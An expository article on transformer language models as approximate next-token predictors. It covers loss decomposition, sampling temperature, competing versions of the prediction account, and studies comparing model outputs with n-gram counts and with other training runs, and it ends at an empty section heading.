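# Transformer language models as approximate next-token predictors, and what that explains about why their outputs vary

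## What it means for a model to approximate the distribution of its training text

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every unit of text that could come next. The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and its central operation, attention, combines information from different positions in the text. A program generates text by picking one unit according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, solely to give high probability to whatever unit actually came next. The result is a base model. Further training on instructions, preferences or rewards (post-training) turns it into an assistant.

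Assistants often give different answers to the same question. One common explanation, the prediction account, is that the training objective leads the model to approximate the conditional distribution of its training text, meaning the probabilities of all possible continuations given the text so far. On this account, outputs should vary where the training text had several plausible continuations.

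### Tokens and the training loss

The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers commonly build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a toy example in *Large Language Models*. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab. Replacing it with d gives dcddc, and then replacing dc with e gives ede. On large collections of internet text, the procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

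The probability of a text x made of n tokens factorises:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds without any assumptions about language. A model that assigns next-token probabilities therefore also defines a probability for every whole document, and if all its next-token probabilities are correct, its distribution over whole documents is correct too.

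Suppose that the words "the cat sat on the" occur ten times in a training text, followed six times by "mat", three times by "floor" and once by "sofa". Treat 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for the moment, as the true probabilities of the source, the process that produced the text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 loses 1 bit when "mat" comes next, 1.737 bits when "floor" does and 2.322 bits when "sofa" does. Weighted by how often each word comes, the average is

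0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 2.322 = 1.353 bits.

This average is the cross-entropy. A model that assigned exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would still have an average loss of 1.295 bits, the lowest possible. This minimum is the entropy of the source, which measures how spread out its distribution is. The remaining 0.06 bits or so are the KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with a distribution that differs from the true one.

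The split holds in general. If p is the true probability of a token and q the model's, then log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q). Averaging both sides over the source gives

expected loss = entropy of the source + KL divergence from source to model.

The expected loss is the entropy of the source text plus the KL divergence between the source and the model. Training cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the source. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove this identity for whole documents. Baptista and colleagues show that the divergence between the distributions over whole documents is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that can precede it. If the family of models is rich enough to contain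 the true conditional probabilities, minimising the loss recovers them.

If "mat" follows a phrase six times in ten in the training text and "floor" sometimes follows it instead, a model that put all its probability on "mat" would be right six times in ten, as often as any single guess can be. But its loss would be infinite the first time "floor" came up. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the variation in a well-trained model's outputs is a result of successful training.

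### Drawing a token

Two independent draws from the true distribution agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so a perfect model run twice on this context gives different words 54% of the time. Draws from the flatter model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, agree only 38% of the time, so an error of 0.06 bits in the loss is large enough to notice in the outputs. Longer texts match less often. If two draws agreed with probability 0.46 at each of ten consecutive tokens, two continuations would be identical about once in 2,400 pairs.

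Temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The network computes a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before this step has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. For example, T = 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

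| Temperature | "mat" | "floor" | "sofa" | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This removes the random draw but does not always find the most probable text. Suppose that "mat" has probability 0.6 and "floor" has 0.3, and that the most likely next token has probability 0.4 after "mat" and 0.9 after "floor". Greedy decoding chooses "mat" and produces a two-token sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the best sequence starting with "floor" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

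A model trained at temperature 1 reproduces the distribution that training aimed at only when sampled at temperature 1. At any other temperature, frequencies in its output will differ from those in the training text even if the model is perfect, so anyone comparing the two has to correct for temperature first.

### Why "approximate" matters

Most contexts occur fewer than ten times in the training text. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, note that in a text of T tokens with a vocabulary of W, a given run of r tokens appears T/Wʳ times on average. They put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 100,000. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. If those tokens were spread evenly, each possible run of three would occur about half a time with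 a vocabulary of 30,000, and one run in 67 would occur once with a vocabulary of 100,000. Real language is far from evenly spread, and stock phrases recur millions of times. But a prompt of several sentences is almost always new, so the training text has no counts for the model to reproduce.

Fitting the training text perfectly would not help either. Developers minimise a loss averaged over a finite collection of documents, and in theory a table of how often each word followed each context would minimise it. For a context that occurred once, the table gives probability 1 to the word that followed. Such a model would therefore allow only one next word in most of the contexts it was trained on, and it would have no prediction for contexts absent from the training text.

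Unlike a table, a transformer uses the same parameters for every context. It represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space, and training adjusts these points together with the later computations. As Baptista and colleagues explain, this lets the model interpolate and so predict after sequences absent from the training data. If "kitten" lies near "cat", the model's prediction after "the kitten sat on the" can draw on what it learned from the ten sentences about the cat. Developers also use regularisation techniques, such as stopping training early, to keep the network from memorising chance features of the sample.

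Even where counts exist, they are weak evidence about the source. A sample of ten would split exactly six, three and one about 11% of the time if the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 7% of the time if they were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ten sentences therefore give little basis for choosing between the two hypotheses, and the model that looked 0.06 bits worse may be the better estimate.

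"The source" is also somewhat loosely defined. Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of the target as all the text on Earth, which training only samples. But developers remove duplicates and harmful material, and they adjust the balance of code, mathematics and prose to improve benchmark scores. The distribution that a model approximates therefore depends partly on developers' choices, and outsiders often do not know its composition.

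Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, note that theory on how closely transformers approximate a source is lacking, and they analyse generalisation for transformers trained to predict the next token. Kong and colleagues also derive error bounds, but for an artificial source in which each document has a hidden context and the next token depends smoothly on the tokens just before it. They warn that this source does not generate text realistically, because probabilities in real language vary by orders of magnitude and their assumptions rule this out. For actual training text, the true conditional probabilities are unknown, and so is the KL divergence between them and the model's predictions.

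### Three claims that share a name

People who call a language model a next-token predictor may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can count against another.

The corpus-count claim is that output probabilities follow frequencies in the training text, so that a model produces "mat" 60% of the time because "mat" came next six times in ten. The formal version is an old statistical method. Kong and colleagues write it as the number of times the last r tokens preceded a given word, divided by the number of times those r tokens occurred. People who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" come close to asserting this claim, and researchers test it when they compare small transformers with n-gram rules, which are based on counts of short runs of tokens. The claim cannot be right for an entire long prompt, because the count is usually zero, so a serious version has to specify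 which part of the context the model matches.

The ideal-predictor claim is that the model approximates the best possible prediction of whatever produced the text. Its best-known defence is by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever compiled the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factor the product. The results section of a scientific paper is similarly hard to predict, because it depends on how an experiment came out.

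In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as the mathematical limit of this idea. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the text so far, gives shorter programs more weight and averages their predictions. For any computable source with probabilities μ, there is a positive constant c such that the predictor gives every string x a probability of at least c·μ(x). It follows that its total excess loss relative to μ is at most log₂(1/c) bits over a text of any length, so the average excess per token shrinks towards zero. No computer can compute this predictor exactly. Chedid also cautions that guarantees for Bayesian prediction under specified assumptions do not transfer automatically to real transformers, and distinguishes two places where a transformer can fall short. Its internal representation may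 have lost information that the prediction needs, or its final step may misuse information that is still there.

Yudkowsky does not claim that GPT-4 came close to this ideal, and he expects it to fail on primes of any significant size. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the essay's title makes a claim about the trained models, but its argument only supports one about the training task. This is a good objection, because we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about what loss a particular network reaches or how it gets there. The same commenter added that synthetic data and post-training had made the question of a purely predictive model academic by 2024.

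The more modest training-objective claim is that training selected for prediction, and that one can infer likely behaviour from this. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) divides the problem a language model has to solve into the training task, the training distribution and the architecture, and looks for the influence of each. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a similar position and calls overemphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels". The claim can be used to predict tendencies but not exact probabilities. Almost any single observation is compatible with it, so outputs count as evidence for it mainly when someone has used it to predict them beforehand.

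In the cat example, the two claims predict different outputs if an earlier paragraph mentioned that the house has bare floors and a new sofa. An ideal predictor would move most of its probability to "floor" and "sofa", whatever the ten sentences in the corpus contained. If a model did the same, the result would refute a corpus-count claim based on the last five words and support the ideal-predictor claim. Under the corpus-count claim, output variance reflects how varied the corpus was after similar words, whereas under the ideal-predictor claim it reflects how much the context leaves uncertain about the process that produced the text.

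### What theory establishes about longer passages

The loss scores one token at a time. Under certain assumptions, Cao and Vempala prove a result against the reasonable concern that a model could score well on each token and still write passages that a simple check could distinguish from the training text.

They formalise the check as a distinguisher, a function that reads a passage's opening and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a derivation contains an arithmetic error. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over positions in documents drawn from the source. The theorem concerns networks trained to the lowest possible loss for their size. If a size is chosen at random from a suitable range, then with probability at least 0.9, comparing the trained network of that size with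 a slightly larger one is enough to obtain a model against which no distinguisher below a set size and running time has an advantage greater than ε. The model size needed grows polynomially with k, the distinguisher's size and 1/ε, and does not depend on the document's length.

The proof shows that any distinguisher could be used to lower the model's loss, although nobody has to find one. If a distinguisher has advantage α against a model, then lowering the probability of the continuations it flags and rescaling the rest reduces the loss by at least α²/4k per token. A somewhat larger network can carry out this correction, so the best network of that larger size must have a loss at least that much lower. If growing the network slightly from some size gains less than ε²/4k, then no distinguisher can have an advantage above ε against the best network of that size, because it would have made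 a bigger gain possible. The loss cannot keep falling by that amount, so almost all sizes in the range meet this condition.

For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), roughly 1/160 of the gap in the cat example. Small differences in loss can matter a lot for longer passages.

The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which carry a set of internal values forward from token to token, not transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest expected loss on the source itself, whereas actual training adjusts the network gradually using a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text would be needed. Their bound on running time is exponential in k, which they suspect is unavoidable for some sources. Their example is again factoring. A short program can check a list of prime factors, but there is no known efficient way to produce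 the list from the number. The advantage is also an average over openings that the source would produce, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still behave oddly on a prompt unlike anything in the training text.

During training, the model always sees the true earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it sees tokens it generated itself. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* reports a minimal planning task on which a transformer and Mamba, a design without attention, both fail. According to the paper, teacher forcing can let a model fit its training data by a shortcut and then fail completely when it has to generate, even on problems of the kind it trained on. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that training reaches the minimum but does not guarantee it.

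### Where variation can enter

A model that approximates a conditional distribution can produce different outputs for several reasons, only one of which is random sampling during generation.

- At any temperature above zero the software draws each token at random. The sampling seed, a number that fixes these draws, makes them repeatable. One early difference changes the context for everything after it.
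- A change in the prompt changes the condition. "The cat sat down on the" is a different context from "the cat sat on the", with its own distribution. Nothing in the factorisation makes the two agree, even where a reader sees no difference in meaning.
- Two training runs on the same text can end with different parameters, because the training seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. One run may give "mat" 0.5 and another 0.6. Contexts unlike anything in the training text leave the most room for disagreement, since the loss constrains them least.
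- Post-training changes the target. Fine-tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to a different, usually much smaller, body of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Baptista and colleagues write it, maximises a reward for the model's own outputs minus a penalty for KL divergence from the earlier model. A model trained this way is no longer aiming only at the distribution of any text.
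- Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If "mat" and "floor" had almost equal probabilities, a difference that small could decide which of them greedy decoding takes.

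## Small transformers compared with counts from their training text

The corpus-count claim is easiest to test on a model whose whole training text fits in a database, because one can look up how often a run of tokens occurred and what came next, then compare those frequencies with the model's probabilities. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this for transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories of about 480 million tokens that GPT-4 wrote from templated prompts. Most of the results concern a model with 160 million parameters. The model is tiny by today's standards and the work is two years old, but Nguyen's rules test the claim more fairly than a plain table of word counts would.

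### Rules that keep, drop or marginalise tokens

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The simplest n-gram rule, given earlier, counts what followed the last few tokens of the context in the training text. Longer runs capture more of the context but occur less often, so there are fewer counts to predict from. Back-off, the traditional compromise, starts with the longest run allowed and removes tokens from the start, one at a time, until the remaining run occurs in the training text. It then uses the counts of what followed that run.

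Each of Nguyen's rules treats each token in the context in one of three ways. It can keep the token, so that matching passages must contain it, drop the token and close the gap, or marginalise the token, which means allowing any token in its place.

Take the context "the cat sat on the" again. One rule drops the first "the", keeps "cat", marginalises "sat" and keeps "on the". With □ standing for any single token, it gives

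probability of "mat" = count("cat □ on the mat") / count("cat □ on the □")

The numerator includes "cat slept on the mat" and "cat lay on the mat" as well as the original wording. If the pattern in the denominator occurs 40 times and "mat" is the last word in 18 of those cases, the rule assigns "mat" a probability of 0.45. If a rule drops "sat" instead of marginalising it, the rule looks for "cat on the" and so counts passages like "she put the cat on the mat", which may continue quite differently.

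The three operations roughly imitate attention, which can use a token or ignore it. Marginalising covers a third case, where the exact word makes little difference. In Nguyen's example, "the tired dog", replacing "tired" with "brown" or "furry" might hardly change what comes next.

The paper compares four procedures, each using at most seven tokens of context. Simple back-off uses the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the training text. Suffix rules also use only a run at the end, but its length is chosen to best match the model's prediction. Subset rules may drop tokens anywhere in the context, and the full set of rules may also marginalise over tokens.

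### Agreement on the most probable token

At each position in a story, Nguyen compared the model's next-token distribution with the one each rule gave. He picked the rule whose distribution had the smallest total variation distance from the model's, then checked whether that rule and the model had the same most probable token. The test covered 100 stories held out from training, about 22,000 tokens.

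| Procedure | Same top token, 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Mean distance from the model, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple back-off | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| Suffix rules | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Subset rules | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| All rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.274 |

Choosing rules by another distance, the largest gap in probability on any single token, raises the last agreement figure to 78.9%. For Wikipedia, Nguyen trained a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on 4.4 billion tokens and tested it on ten held-out passages of 2,048 tokens each. The full set of rules agreed with this model on 67.7% of tokens using the largest-gap distance and 65.0% using total variation. Simple back-off agreed on 43.9%, and using more than three tokens of context barely improved its agreement.

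One held-out story contains the text "Roxy loved to climb". Before "climb", the top prediction of both the model and the best rule was "play", apparently because characters in these stories who love to do something mostly love to play. The rule kept "loved to" and the full stop before Roxy's name but marginalised the name. A little later, after the word "She", the model's top prediction was "would", while the best available rule's was "climb" because it matched "loved to climb" earlier in the passage.

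Nguyen also trained models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters for one pass each over TinyStories. Agreement with the full set of rules, which use up to seven tokens, barely changed with size, at 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2%. The larger models predicted held-out stories better, with loss falling from 1.43 to 1.22 nats. Their predictions did, however, move further from those of rules based on a single token.

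### Picking the rule after seeing the prediction

The 78% figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because for every token the procedure picks the rule whose prediction is closest to the model's. At seven tokens of context, the full set has 378 distinct rules by Nguyen's count, though the counting method that reproduces his totals for one to six tokens gives 610. Someone who had only the training text and the prompt would not know which rule to use.

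Nguyen himself calls the result a description, not an explanation, because an explanation would have to say in advance when a given rule applies and why. He also considers an absurd set of rules with one rule per vocabulary item, each putting all its probability on its own token. One of these rules would always match the model's top choice. He replies that such rules would be far from the model in total variation. If the model split its probability evenly between two tokens, a rule that put all its probability on one of them would be 0.5 away. The mean distances in the table fall as the sets grow, so he concludes that the richer sets approximate the model better.

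This reply answers only part of the worry. Adding rules to a set can never increase the smallest distance, so some fall was certain before the experiment. A control could show how much of the fall is luck, for example by fitting the same rules to the model's predictions for a different context. The rules match the model more often than the model's top choice matches the next word in the stories, which it does 69.6% of the time. This comparison doesn't help much, because the best rule is chosen after seeing the model's prediction, while the model has to guess the next word.

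Simple back-off is the only one of the four procedures that fixes its choice in advance, so its 56.7% is the fairest measure of how well corpus counts predict the model's output. Its mean distance of 0.466 means that, on average, almost half the probability would have to move between tokens to turn the back-off distribution into the model's. This distance matters more for output variance than agreement on the top token, because a rule and a model can both favour "mat" while one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.5. Even when the best rule was chosen afterwards, the mean distance was 0.274. For comparison, the two distributions in the cat example (0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are only 0.1 apart.

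### Contexts on which training runs agree

Nguyen's other main result is more relevant to why outputs vary. He trained the 160-million-parameter model five times on the same stories, changing only the order of the training data. He then sampled about 6,000 seven-token sequences from the training text, ranging from unique to very common, and gave each to all five models. For each sequence, he computed the average total variation distance between pairs of models, which he calls model variance, and the average distance from the five models to the suffix rule that best matched them as a group.

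Any relation between how much the models' predictions differ and how far they are from a shared rule is partly arithmetic. If two models' predictions are 0.4 apart, no rule can be less than 0.2 from both. In general, the average distance from the models to a shared rule is at least half the average distance between the models, so no rule can fit all the models well in a context where their predictions differ widely. But close agreement does not guarantee that a rule fits, because five models could make nearly the same prediction without it resembling any count in the training text.

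When the five models agreed, some suffix rule tended to be close to all their predictions, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. If a run of seven tokens occurs only once in that text, a rule based on counts gives probability 1 to the token that followed it. The models came close to this rule for some of these runs, but for others they gave that token almost no probability. Many of the mismatches disappeared once Nguyen allowed shorter runs. For instance, an otherwise unique passage may end in "once upon a", and a model can rely on those three words because they occur often in the training text.

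The raw count of a context was a poorer guide to how much the models agreed. They agreed more, on average, about contexts that occurred more often, but disagreement varied widely at low and middling counts, and a high count did not guarantee agreement. One reason may be that the prompts were somewhat unusual for the models, however common the words. During training, a model is almost never given seven tokens on their own. They usually come at the end of a longer passage, and the loss rewards predictions that use all of it. Nguyen checked this for single tokens by training a second model that could use only one token of context. Its predictions came much closer to the counts than the ordinary model's did.

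Nguyen found nearly the same pattern with about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia. The pattern fits the prediction account reasonably well, because the loss constrains a prediction tightly when the training text contains a lot of relevant evidence, which can include passages that match only part of the context. He also suggests treating high-variance predictions as noise. They may be noise, but each of the five models might instead have learned different regularities and applied them consistently. Five runs with different data orders cannot distinguish between these explanations.

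### Larger sets of runs

Training runs can differ in their random initial weights as well as in the order of their data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both in *PolyPythias*, a collection of ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models were trained on the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens.

At a given size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, whose loss jumped during training and whose accuracy was lower. Even runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two models always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two science tests.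 If the models chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on about 62% of questions at that level.

Agreement had been higher early in training, with kappa near 0.7 after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were defaulting to the same wrong answer at that stage, so their agreement fell as they learned.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, traced this in the predictions themselves. They took five of the ten runs at each size and measured the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token distributions, over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. It went through four phases:

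- Up to about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, so the runs were close to one another.
- Up to about step 256, the runs moved even closer. They were learning how common each token is, regardless of context, and the answer is the same for all of them.
- Up to about step 2,000, the runs moved sharply apart as they began to use the context.
- After that they slowly moved together again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

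The loss fell throughout. Models can improve while becoming less alike. Two models that predict from word frequencies alone make the same poor predictions, and each can then improve by learning different regularities first. The ideal predictor is unique, so runs that got close enough to it would have to make similar predictions. Models of up to 410 million parameters evidently did not get that close.

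The remaining disagreement between runs was low on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and higher on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, runs ended further apart than they had been before training. Disagreement was also low on tokens that a trained model predicted with near certainty. Otherwise predictability had little effect, and runs disagreed about as much on tokens with a surprisal of 2 bits as on those with 8 bits. This is evidence against the simplest version of the prediction account, which implies that models should differ mainly where the text is hard to predict.

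One of the five runs, seed 3, is among the two that van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers at 410 million parameters, so the result at that size may overstate the normal level of disagreement. Runs tend to agree more as model size increases, so the same measurement for much larger models would be useful. Somebody who uses a single released model sees none of this variation. It matters when a developer retrains the model, or when people treat one run's answer as what the data implies.

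### Count comparisons up to 12 billion parameters

Nguyen's models were small enough to train specifically for the research. For larger models, researchers depend on developers to publish the training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their published training text, the Pile. Including smaller models of several designs, the study covered 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

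They collected words from natural sentences that were not in the training data and recorded the probability each model gave to the actual word. They then tried to reproduce the logarithm of this probability from three quantities: how common the word is; its probability given the four words before it, computed from counts with back-off; and how similar its meaning is to that of the context, measured by comparing word vectors made by other researchers.

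This test is stricter than Nguyen's in one important respect, because a linear regression gives each of the three quantities a single weight for all words and can't use a new rule for each token. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights on about 78,000 words and checked them on another 39,000, where the fit was almost as good.

The three quantities explained the most variance in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when models have learned word frequencies and not much else. The peak was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The fit then fell steeply and levelled off. It fell furthest in the largest models, but even there the three quantities explained at least half the variance. As training went on, word frequency on its own mattered less and the five-word counts mattered more, and this shift was greater in larger models. Nguyen had seen something similar in his stories,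 where the model's predictions first approached the short rules and later moved away from them towards rules with six or seven tokens.

The largest Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks at about the same time as the simple quantities began to explain less of their behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were using more complex cues.

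Three crude quantities explain half the variance, which is a lot, but this does not show that the models reproduce the frequencies of their own corpus. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the analysis with the corpora swapped, using OpenWebText counts for models trained on the Pile and the reverse, and the results hardly changed. The counts therefore probably capture mostly general patterns of English. "Of" is common and "ocelot" is rare in any large collection of English text, so the predictions of a model that has learned this will correlate with counts from almost any corpus.

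The same problem affects comparisons between models. In a set of small models trained on the same data, with three designs and six seeds each, Michaelov and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.93 between the models' log-probabilities from step 80 onwards. This may be compatible with the disagreement in the PolyPythias runs because, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, correlation can be nearly perfect between models whose distributions differ. If two models predicted words only from their overall frequencies, and one had a flatter distribution, as with a higher temperature, their log-probabilities would correlate almost perfectly, but samples from the flatter one would be far more varied. A high correlation shows that models rank words similarly, but is little evidence of how much their outputs vary.

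### Changing the word frequencies in the corpus

Changing the training corpus gives better evidence that the particular corpus matters. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on up to four web corpora, using the same recipe each time. They asked whether a base model does better on a benchmark when its corpus and the benchmark use words in similar proportions.

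Their measure is the cross-entropy from the first section, applied to single words. If Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its share in the corpus, then

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w).

A lower cross-entropy means that the corpus gives more of its text to the words the benchmark uses. On all ten benchmarks, models trained on corpora with lower cross-entropy had higher accuracy. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in every corpus, so the corpora differed in how often they used those words. Word frequency can affect these scores directly because the software computes the probability of each candidate answer and selects the most probable one, rather than having the model write an answer.

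Web corpora differ in much more than word frequencies, and with only three or four corpora, a matching order on one benchmark could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues therefore also varied the frequencies within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by how much each raised the cross-entropy with a group of seven benchmarks, discarded the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of the rest. In the DCLM corpus, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each larger cut, by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Four benchmarks outside the group showed no such trend. In the FineWeb-Edu corpus, the gain was about 8 points per bit, and most of it came from the first cut.

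Most of the gain did not come from benchmark questions leaking into the training text. With the strictest filter, the DCLM model gained 4.1 points over one trained on a random selection of documents, and 3.4 points of this remained when Kim and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with the test items. It is less clear that word frequency caused the gain, because documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary are also likely to share its subjects and style, and a filter on words selects for all of these.

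So the contents of the corpus do affect the model's probabilities, as both the corpus-count claim and the ideal-predictor claim imply. But, as one would expect, single-word counts did not rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar or arithmetic, or on tests in languages other than English. Grammar and arithmetic depend on the order and combination of words, which a word count discards. All the main results concern base models, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives post-training.

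### Counts taken from the prompt

Corpus counts also leave out anything a model learns from the prompt itself, which Nguyen excluded on purpose. For example, a story can introduce a made-up name and then use it in a predictable way, but the training-text counts have no entry for that name.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which only statistics from the current prompt are useful. The test uses small, randomly generated artificial languages. Each language is a machine with 4 to 12 internal states, and each state allows a few equally likely symbols, which lead to other states. A prompt consists of 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model has to predict each next symbol. The test languages differ from the training languages, so knowing how often "h" followed "n" in training doesn't help, and the model has to infer from the prompt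 which symbols can follow which.

Transformers did this better than the other network designs, and Akyürek and colleagues identified part of the mechanism. In an eight-layer model, two early layers attended to preceding symbols, so that each position carried information about the two symbols before it. A later layer used this information to find earlier matches, so when the prompt ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had followed "nh" earlier in the prompt. This amounts to an n-gram lookup that uses the prompt instead of the training text.

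The large transformer behaved more like a model that counts short runs of symbols in the prompt than like one that had worked out the hidden machine. Over the first 100 symbols of each prompt, its predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.21 from those of a model that counted three-symbol runs. The distance was 0.16 from a small network that received only such counts and learned how to weigh short runs against long ones, and 0.36 from the true language.

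After a few dozen symbols, even a perfect reasoner would be unsure which language it was reading, so its predictions would also differ from the truth. The transformer's distance of 0.36 from the truth is therefore not enough to conclude that it fell well short of the ideal predictor. Akyürek and colleagues had no efficient way to compute the ideal predictions for comparison. They did compare the transformer with a standard algorithm for inferring the hidden machine, and the distance of 0.31 between the two means that the transformer was not closely imitating that algorithm.

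These were small models trained on artificial data in 2024, but the mechanism seems useful for real text too. Adding ready-made attention heads of this kind to language models with 340 million parameters cut their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, by up to 6.7%. A 6.7% cut lowers the loss by about 0.1 bits per token.

So a model's outputs can vary because the relevant frequencies can change from one prompt to the next, even when the model stays the same. A table of counts from the training text would not show this change.

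### Structure shared across contexts

A transformer uses the same parameters for every context, so its predictions for different contexts should depend on one another, unlike the separate entries in a count table. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) measured how strong this dependence is in several open models, including 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, whose training text is public.

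They filled a large matrix with a model's predictions. Each row corresponds to a history, a piece of text that could serve as a prompt. Each column corresponds to a possible continuation and one candidate for the token after it. The entry is the model's log-probability for that token after the history and continuation, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. In a low-rank matrix, every row is a weighted sum of the same few basic rows, whereas no row would help reconstruct another if predictions after different histories were unrelated.

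The matrices, with up to 10,000 histories, were close to low rank. A standard check uses the singular values, which give the size of each successive component. In OLMo-7b, the i-th value fell roughly as 1/i^0.536. Golowich and colleagues stress that an exponent of 0.5 is a threshold. Above it, a fixed number of components can reach any given accuracy however large the matrix grows, while below it the number has to grow with the matrix. An untrained model had an exponent of 0.374, so training creates the structure, and most of it appears early in training. But 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold. If the power law held exactly, capturing 90% of the squared size of an unlimited matrix would still take tens of trillions of components. The evidence for low-rank structure is stronger for the measured matrices than for larger ones.

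Low rank alone would not rule out counting. If a model used only the last five tokens, its predictions would not depend on the history once the continuation was five tokens long, so all its rows would be the same and the rank would be low. But the real models' rows differed systematically, and histories with similar rows tended to have similar meanings. The weighted sums that related histories to one another also largely held when the continuations were random tokens, and to some extent they carried over from one model to another.

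Golowich and colleagues used these relations to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, then sampled a continuation by combining the model's predictions after those other prompts. The KL divergence from the model's real predictions, added up over 15 tokens, was 2.85, or 4.95 when the other prompts were jumbles of tokens. Giving OLMo-1b only five tokens of context was much worse, with a total of nearly 18 in both experiments. The method needs the model's predictions on the target prompt to find the weights, so it demonstrates structure but can't yet forecast what a model will do with an untried prompt.

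## Birthdays and other facts that the training text states once

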